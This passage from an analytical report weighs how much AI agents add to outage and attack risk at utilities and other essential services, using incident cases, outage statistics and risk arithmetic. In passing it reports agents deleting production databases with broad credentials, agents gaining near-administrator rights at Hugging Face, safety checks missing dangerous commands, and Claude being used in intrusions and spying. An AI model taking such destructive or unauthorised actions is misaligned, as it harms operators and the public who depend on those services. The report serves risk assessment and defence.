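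A stop of this kind works best when the damage takes many steps. PocketOS lost its database to a single request, so a program that reacts to patterns would have had nothing to detect. Even when there is a pattern, monitoring may miss it. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes running agents on a copy of the institute's own research platform. One basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agents' actions, while a more advanced one flagged some.

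The main ongoing problem is false alarms, because operators who get too many stop paying attention, just as they do when asked for too many approvals. Stopping an agent can also be dangerous. An agent halted halfway through a repair may leave a server in worse condition than before, and a plant that relies on AI needs something to take over when the AI stops. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) therefore advises operators to make AI-enabled processes fall back to conventional automation or manual control.

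### Backups the agent cannot reach

Backups can turn a permanent loss into an outage, though they don't block the destructive command. Keeping them in a separate account and practising restores both take money and time, and neither has a visible benefit until something goes wrong.

Even a good backup lacks any data added after it was made. If the company copies its billing database at midnight and the agent deletes the database at 6 p.m., 18 hours of payment records are missing. A backup also can't undo a data theft or make up for the hours when dispatchers had no records. The most common failure is presumably keeping the backups in the same place as the original, as PocketOS did.

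### Three safeguards that each fail one time in ten

Suppose a destructive command has to get past human approval, a deletion lock and a backup, and each fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or one in a thousand. Now suppose the lock and the backup fail for the same reason. One time in ten the agent is holding an administrator's credential, which can both remove the lock and erase the backup. The calculation becomes

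0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

or one in a hundred. Each safeguard is exactly as reliable as before, and a manager who tested them one at a time would find nothing wrong.

In the invented example near the start, 10,000 agents hit systems behind essential services with destructive commands twice a year. One of those commands would do serious damage about every 500 years with independent safeguards, but about every 50 years with the shared credential.

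Anthropic's experiment shows that real safeguards can miss the same dangerous commands. The automatic check missed 116 of 1,053. If the testers had been equally likely to refuse any command, they would have caught about 16 of those 116, but they caught six. Having the testers review the commands that the check let through would have lowered the share missed only from 11.0% to 10.4%, perhaps because commands that looked harmless to the model also looked harmless to people.

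Safeguards are less likely to fail together when they work from different information. Anthropic's check receives only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, without the material the agent has read or its justifications for those actions. A malicious web page that takes over the agent therefore can't pass instructions directly to the check. Safeguards also need separate credentials, which an operator can test by listing the safeguards and identifying which ones a single stolen key would disable.

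### What governments advise and what the law requires

In guidance that CISA (2026) announced on 1 May, the six agencies tell organisations to limit agents to low-risk tasks and never to grant them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. Until standards mature, they advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. A task's risk depends partly on the credential the agent uses for it.

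The guidance is about IT. For operational technology, nine agencies, including the German and Dutch ones, published the separate principles in December 2025. Their firmest statement is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" there. They also advise operators to:

- send data out of the OT network for the AI to analyse, without giving it a lasting way in;
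- limit active control by AI unless a human is in the loop;
- test AI away from live equipment first;
- keep up the manual skills that staff would need if the AI failed.

CISA and its partners state that following the principles is voluntary. A utility that ignores either document breaks no law by doing so.

Annex III of the EU's AI Act, which is binding, classes AI as high-risk if its maker intends it as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The duties that follow include risk management, logging and human oversight. They were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027. A system that monitors water pressure for danger may well count as a safety component, but an agent that maintains the water company's servers probably doesn't, even if its permissions would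 let it do more harm.

Older rules on electricity may matter more in practice. In the United States, the Critical Infrastructure Protection standards of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation are mandatory for the high-voltage grid. They require companies to restrict access to important control systems, manage changes to them and keep recovery plans, and these duties still apply when an agent makes the change. The standards mostly don't cover local distribution networks. Rules for water are much lighter. Federal law requires water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks and plan for emergencies, which leaves out a town the size of Braham.

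### The case for using agents in defence

All of these safeguards contain mistakes, and agents are good at finding them. AISI spent two weeks using agents to look for faults in the copy of its platform, assuming an attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access. The agents found several serious flaws, including one that let a user impersonate others and reach their data. Exploiting it took five steps, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found it for under £150, and computing for the whole project cost less than £1,000.

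Those prices don't include the cost of staff. Asking a model to read the source code was the easiest method to set up, but it ended up the most expensive because experienced engineers had to sort the real problems from many exaggerated ones. A small water company has nobody to do that. AISI's staff were also unusually expert, so its results may be hard to repeat.

Refusing to use agents is also risky, because a flaw that the owner doesn't look for stays open, and an attacker can run the same search from outside, as the Monterrey intruder did with Claude. AI Now would keep agents out of cyber defence altogether, and its demonstration that hostile software can hijack a security agent is a good reason not to run one on a live network. But AISI ran its search in a separate copy with no real data. A utility that can afford such a copy gets much of the benefit without letting an agent change anything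 that customers depend on. The case for using agents is weaker when they respond to attacks as they happen, because they then need the power to disconnect live systems.

### Well-run and poorly resourced operators

The fourth premise, that safeguards sometimes fail, is true of every operator, but operators differ in how many safeguards must fail at once for a destructive command to do lasting damage. A well-run utility would normally limit an agent's permissions, have a second person review destructive commands, and keep a backup in another account. Lasting damage would then require a weakness shared by these safeguards or an unlucky combination of failures, so they would rarely fail badly enough to allow it. An operator's size and wealth don't guarantee this protection. Review didn't prevent the Optus outage, and Amazon didn't require it for Kiro.

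A small operator may have one administrator account, keep its backups in that account, and rely on a single employee to approve requests while doing other work. If its agent uses that account, one credential is enough to get past nearly every safeguard, and almost any serious mistake by the agent could cause serious damage. The agent's actions might also go unnoticed, since poor monitoring was common among the organisations that Dragos assessed.

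That makes the loss of records likely, but the water may keep flowing, because small systems often have less automation to lose and staff may still be able to work the pumps by hand while someone rebuilds the computers. The most useful repairs are to give the agent a narrower role and to keep a copy of the records under a login it can't use. Both are fairly cheap and take a few days of work by someone who understands cloud permissions, but small water companies tend not to employ such a person.

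## How often such harm needs a capable AI

On Friday 13 November 2026, nearly all flights due to leave American airports stayed on the ground for more than four hours. Outlook and other Microsoft 365 services had failed worldwide the day before. Some people suspected AI, partly because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, had just announced the nationwide rollout of an AI-assisted planning tool. Carr reports in *Could the FAA's AI Rollout be Connected to the National Ground Stop?* that the homeland security secretary would not rule anything out that evening, and that the tool's maker denied any role.

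By the next afternoon, FAA head Bryan Bedford saw "zero evidence of anything AI-related", according to Hindustan Times' *FAA administrator Bryan Bedford says nationwide ground stop for ‘the right reasons’*. Microsoft also said that AI had not caused its outage. Both failures had ordinary causes, as one would expect from the counterargument about marginal risk.

### A router in Arkansas and a bug from July

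Bedford gave Congress a preliminary account of the ground stop on 1 December. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* and Travel Noire (2026) describe roughly this sequence:

1. On 21 October a technician from L3Harris, the contractor that runs the FAA's telecoms network, tried to install a router at a remote site in El Dorado, Arkansas. The attempt failed.
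2. The technician returned on 13 November, unaware that the site's main fibre-optic line had a fault that kept the router from configuring itself properly.
3. He had great difficulty with the installation and eventually forced it through.
4. The router flooded a backup copper line with messages, and older equipment on the network became unstable.
5. Radar and radio links became unreliable at 17 of the 22 regional control centres, and the FAA stopped departures.

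Some radar and radio links kept working, and about 3,500 aircraft already in the air landed safely. The Straits Times' *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue* reports more than 18,000 cancelled flights over three days and more than 1.5 million affected passengers. The ground stop counts as serious damage, even though nobody was hurt, because it stopped a country's air travel for hours.

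The parties still disagree about who was at fault. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy says the router was sound and L3Harris configured it badly, and he has asked his department's inspector general to investigate (MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop*). People familiar with a November call between officials and the makers of the two routers told the Wall Street Journal that the makers seemed to blame each other. The newspaper also saw a review in which Cisco, one of the makers, found that L3Harris was slow to detect the problem and so prolonged it (Hindustan Times' *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop*). All of these explanations involve routers, lines and the people who looked after them, so AI is unlikely to have been a cause.

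The work went ahead on a busy Friday afternoon because Duffy's department had expected activity at such a remote site to have little or no effect on national airspace (KSL's *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed*). Optus engineers had also rated their upgrade as low risk.

Microsoft's outage began with a bug in a fix for its gateway servers, which direct traffic to its online services. The company released the fix in July and extended it worldwide over several weeks, but the bug caused no visible trouble for more than three months. Microsoft's tests had missed it because they used different traffic and older machines with fewer processor cores (ITPro, *Microsoft 365 outage*, 2026). On 12 November, a routine switch sent extra Teams traffic through the gateway while about 14% of its servers were out of service. As servers froze, their traffic moved to the remaining ones, and more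 froze. At the worst point, more than 80% had stopped responding.

Exchange Online, the email service, was down for 23 hours and 50 minutes. IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports problems in more than 70 countries and at hundreds of British hospitals, family doctors' practices and community health services. Some hospitals cancelled operations, and the failure disrupted urgent cancer referrals. One consultancy estimated the losses at about $7 billion. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) reports that no business messages were permanently lost. Microsoft sells AI agents and has an interest in clearing them of blame, but it has named a specific defect and explained how each stage of the outage followed from the last.

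AWS, Chase and United Airlines also had failures that month, which made it look as if something new was happening. Rob Karas, an official at CISA, had his team compare that week's network outages with those of the previous 52 weeks. He said at a conference on 18 November that they were "up a little bit", but not significantly (MeriTalk (2026)). A count of outages treats a national ground stop the same as a small provider's brief outage, so it can't show whether the damage was unusual. It does suggest that the impression of a sudden increase came mostly from two very large events.

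An earlier ground stop is an even closer parallel to the accidents with agents. In January 2023 the FAA halted domestic departures after the system that warns pilots of hazards failed. Contractors had unintentionally deleted files while trying to synchronize the system's live database with its backup (The Hill's *FAA finds outage was unintentionally caused by contractors*). If an agent had deleted the files, this would probably be the best-known case in the debate.

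### What usually causes outages

Europe has some of the best public statistics on why telecom services fail. Operators must report major incidents to national authorities, which pass the reports to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. *Telecom Security Incidents 2024* (Naydenov, Rodrigues Carvalho and Taurins, 2025) counts 188 incidents for that year and measures the harm in user hours, which are equivalent to customer-hours.

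| Cause | Incidents | User hours lost | Average per incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| System failure | 113 (60%) | 548 million (31%) | 4.8 million |
| Human error | 35 (19%) | 402 million (23%) | 11.5 million |
| Natural phenomena | 25 (13%) | 605 million (35%) | 24.2 million |
| Malicious action | 15 (8%) | 184 million (11%) | 12.3 million |

Arson caused the loss of 93 million user hours, deliberate cable cuts 61 million and cable theft 30 million, which together make up the entire total for malicious incidents. Hacking therefore seems to have caused almost no lost hours for European telecoms users that year.

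Faulty software changes and updates matter more for agents, because changing software is what many agents do. They contributed to 14% of incidents but accounted for 515 million lost user hours, about 30% of the total and well above the figure for cable cuts. ENISA classifies some of them as human error and others as system failures. Much of the harm in 2024 therefore came from the kind of work operators may give to agents, though floods and wind, which agents can't cause, also accounted for a large part.

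These shares vary widely from year to year. According to ENISA, human error accounted for 90% of the user hours lost in 2021, about 5% in 2023 and 23% in 2024. A few huge incidents probably decide each year's result. The 2023 figure alone is therefore a poor guide to how much human error matters in other years.

In data centres, by contrast, power problems remain the leading cause of outages with a real impact, according to Uptime Institute's *Uptime Announces Annual Outage Analysis Report 2026* (2026), which draws on surveys and public reports. The most common human error is staff not following an established procedure. IT and network problems caused 23% of major outages in 2024, and Uptime links their growth to badly managed changes and wrong settings, according to CBINews (2026), a Chinese trade publication. Bad weather is the usual cause of electricity supply failures, and in the United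 States a few big storms can account for most of the hours customers spend without power in a year.

Outages per data centre have also fallen for five years in a row, though Uptime says the improvement is slowing. This is mildly reassuring because companies began using agents widely during this period. But other things changed too, so we can't tell from the trend what effect agents had, and the operators in Uptime's surveys may use few agents for anything important.

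### Intrusions that needed little skill

Attackers haven't needed much help either. Hammer recounts from official documents that the controller intruders reached near Aliquippa in November 2023 was connected to the internet and still had its factory password. It was one of at least 75 controllers of the same make that a group linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard compromised in the United States, at least 34 of them in water and wastewater systems. The attackers at Muleshoe, where the water tank overflowed, had guessed a password.

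In May 2024 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reported that over 70% of the water systems its inspectors had checked since the previous September broke basic federal rules on cybersecurity. Its examples included unchanged default passwords, a single login shared by all staff, and former employees who still had access, all of which an intruder could exploit without AI.

Skilled attackers have also broken into infrastructure networks without AI. In February 2024, CISA and the FBI reported that Chinese state hackers had been inside some American infrastructure networks for at least five years, apparently so they could disrupt services in a crisis. For most of that time, no capable AI agent was available.

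The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, and many of them are apparently easy to get into. Such easy intrusions probably haven't caused more harm because few people want to attack a small town's water, and those who get in seldom know how to do more than stop a pump or overfill a tank. If so, AI does little to help an intruder get past a factory password, but it could help more by explaining what the equipment does, as Claude did in Monterrey.

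### Three classes of harm

The cases fall into three classes: harm that needs no AI, harm that needs only a weak agent with wide permissions, and harm that needs a capable agent. The class depends on whether the harm would still have happened without the AI, or with a much weaker model in its place.

| What the harm needed | Cases |
|---|---|
| No AI | Ukraine's blackout in 2015; Colonial Pipeline; Synnovis; CrowdStrike; Optus; the AWS outage of October 2025; the smaller Polish heating plant; Aliquippa and Muleshoe; the ground stops of 2023 and 2026; Microsoft 365 |
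| A weak agent with wide permissions | Replit; PocketOS; Grigorev's course records; Kiro, if the Financial Times is right |
| A capable agent | the break-ins at Hugging Face, at the three organisations in Anthropic's tests, and at the Medicare portal |

The agent at PocketOS ran on one of the best models of its time, but the deletion took only one short request and a powerful key, so a much weaker model could have done it. Kiro is harder to place because Amazon says an engineer could have caused the same outage by hand, which would move it up a row. Skilled humans could also have broken into Hugging Face, but nobody had asked them to, and a weak agent would have stayed stuck on its test.

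The Monterrey case doesn't fit any category in the table because the attempt on the utility's industrial server failed and did no harm to the water supply. The July 2026 attacks on American water systems can't be classified until investigators establish what the AI-generated scripts did.

Every case that caused serious damage is in the "no AI" row, which is the best evidence for the counterargument. The blackout in Ukraine, the fuel shortage, the failed emergency calls and the ground stop were all much worse for the public than anything an agent has done. But the row covers more than a decade of failures at organisations of every kind, while the agent cases come from about 18 months and mostly from software companies.

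The accidents with weak agents fit an argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University. They worry more about an AI system's power, meaning its ability to change its environment, than about its intelligence or capability. They argue that people largely decide how much power a system gets, so they can limit the danger without limiting the model, using familiar methods such as least privilege, monitoring and fail-safes. They also expect that a system will have to perform reliably in minor work before anyone trusts it with important work, which should expose a reckless system early.

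This seems right about PocketOS. A key with narrower rights would have prevented the loss whichever model was using it, while a better model with the same key would only have made the loss less likely. A water company that gives its agent an administrator's credential therefore shouldn't be reassured that the agent runs on an older, less capable model.

The argument is weaker for the break-ins, because the agents acquired power that nobody had given them. At Hugging Face, they used their capabilities to gain something close to administrator rights within days. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that this was a failure of ordinary security and that stronger defences would have stopped it. That is partly true, but more capable intruders require stronger defences, so capability still matters.

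### What agents would add to the total

The marginal risk of agents can be negative, because they may prevent outages that people would have caused. Suppose a hypothetical industry has 100 outages a year, 60 from changes that people make to its systems and 40 from other causes, such as storms and broken equipment. Agents then take over 30% of the changes, which used to cause 18 outages a year. Whether total outages rise or fall depends on how often the agents fail compared with the people they replaced.

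- If agents fail half as often, they cause 9 outages instead of 18, and the total falls to 91.
- If they fail equally often, the total stays at 100.
- If they fail twice as often, they cause 36, and the total rises to 118.

Even in the worst of these cases, 82 of the 118 outages do not involve agents. Agents cause the other 36, but 18 of those would have happened anyway, so counting all 36 would overstate the added harm by a factor of two.

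So far the number of changes has stayed the same, which is unlikely. An agent makes changes more cheaply than a person does, so companies will probably make more of them. If *g* is how many changes agents make for each one they took over, and *k* is their failure rate relative to people's, the yearly total is

82 + 18 × g × k

| Agents' failure rate | Same number of changes | Twice as many | Five times as many |
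|---|---|---|---|
| Half of people's | 91 | 100 | 127 |
| Equal to people's | 100 | 118 | 172 |
| Twice people's | 118 | 154 | 262 |

Agents that make fewer mistakes per change than engineers won't necessarily cause fewer outages. If they make half as many mistakes per change but twice as many changes, they will cause just as many outages, and if they make five times as many changes, they will cause more. The company may still be better off, since some of the extra changes are presumably repairs and improvements that prevent other outages.

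Nobody has published a good estimate of *k* for live systems at essential operators, and there are reasons to expect either a low or a high value. Uptime's finding that staff often skip procedures counts in favour of agents, which don't get bored and can follow the same checklist every time. The technician in El Dorado forced an installation that wasn't working. A well-designed agent might have stopped and reported the fault, or it might have acted as the PocketOS agent did when it met an obstacle. In Ji and colleagues' tests, agents hardly hesitated more when a mistake would be irreversible.

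The calculation also counts every outage as equal, which can be misleading. In the European figures for 2024, the average incident due to human error led to more than twice as many lost user hours as the average system failure. If agents made fewer but larger mistakes than people, the number of outages could fall while the harm rose. Uptime Institute warns more generally that more automation can bring different kinds of problems.

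### Whether old causes make a new one small

Storms and human error cause most outages, but it doesn't follow that AI agents aren't worth much worry, as some people who make the counterargument claim. A new cause is rare in past records even if it later becomes common. Hospital managers in 2005, for example, would have found almost no ransomware in their records. Any harm from agents would also add to the harm from storms, even if storms do more damage.

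Past figures are least reliable for attacks, because agents may change how many people try. As an invented example, suppose 20 groups are willing and able to attack utilities, each makes ten attempts a year, and one attempt in 100 does real harm, for a total of two harmful attacks a year. Now suppose AI tools let another 200 less skilled people make ten attempts each, and only one in 500 does real harm. That adds four harmful attacks a year, which triples the total to six.

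Some evidence suggests that agents can do the work this would require. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that Claude had done an estimated 80% to 90% of the hands-on work in a spying campaign against about 30 targets. As Hammer notes, this is one company's account of its own product, which outsiders can't check, and Anthropic admits that Claude sometimes invented credentials. The campaign also doesn't show that unskilled people can now do the same, since a skilled group may have been directing it. Like Dragos, Hammer concludes that AI has given attackers speed and stamina but no new weapon. Weak passwords are common, though, and speed and stamina help an attacker most when there are thousands of them to exploit.

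The counterargument is stronger as advice about spending. A small water company that reads about rogue agents might buy a product to detect them and leave its factory-set passwords unchanged. Attention tends to follow the latest frightening event, and officials' funding requests can change quickly as a result. After the ground stop, Duffy nearly doubled his request for air traffic control to about $50 billion, although a government audit in September had found no reliable estimate of the programme's lifetime cost (AVweb's *Duffy Grilled Over Nationwide Ground Stop*). AI wasn't the reason for the request, and the FAA's old network did need replacing.

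Choosing whether to guard against old or new causes of harm is often easier because some precautions help against both. Keeping a backup under a separate login and changing one system at a time help against a careless contractor, an intruder with a stolen password, and an AI agent that makes a mistake. A utility that does neither should probably take these steps first, whatever it believes about AI, and consider products that only detect AI agents later.

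### What a clean record can show

No AI agent is publicly known to have seriously damaged an essential service. The more chances agents have had to cause such damage, the more reassuring this is. The rule of three is a rough way to estimate the risk: if an event hasn't happened in *n* independent trials, one can be about 95% confident that its chance per trial is below 3/*n*.

The rule estimates the highest true rate that would still leave at least a 5% chance of a clean record. If the chance of the event in each trial is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

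The FAA's router programme is a real example. L3Harris had completed 68 installations without incident, a senator pointed out at a hearing covered by AVweb. By the rule of three, that record was consistent with a failure rate of up to 3/68, or about 4.4%, which would mean about 160 failures across the full programme of more than 3,600 routers. Trouble occurred at the very next site, although the record may have made the job seem safe.

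For agents at utilities, a trial might be one agent with dangerous permissions working for a year. The figures below are invented, and the last column assumes that utilities later run 10,000 such agents.

| Agent-years without a disaster | Upper bound per agent per year | Disasters a year that this allows |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The true rate could be far below any of these bounds, or even zero, because each bound is only the highest rate that the clean record doesn't rule out. Nobody outside the utilities knows which row is closest to the truth, but the top one is more plausible than the bottom one. Uptime Institute (2026) surveyed more than 800 data-centre owners and operators and found that they trusted AI more for low-risk jobs such as analysing sensor readings than for autonomous control. If utilities are equally cautious, few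 agents have had the chance to cause a disaster.

Counting calendar years is even less informative. The shortcut is inaccurate with only three trials, but the full formula still works, and it shows that three years without a disaster are consistent with a 63% chance of one in each year.

The rule also assumes that every trial happens under the same conditions. Microsoft's gateway fix ran worldwide for more than three months, an enormous number of trials, but none involved that much traffic on so few servers. The Arkansas site had a faulty fibre line, which the earlier sites may not have had. An agent's conditions change faster than a router's, because its owners replace the underlying model every few months, widen its permissions as they come to trust it, and connect it to more systems. If an agent could only restart a billing server in 2025, its clean record is almost no evidence that its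 successor will be safe with an administrator's role in 2027.
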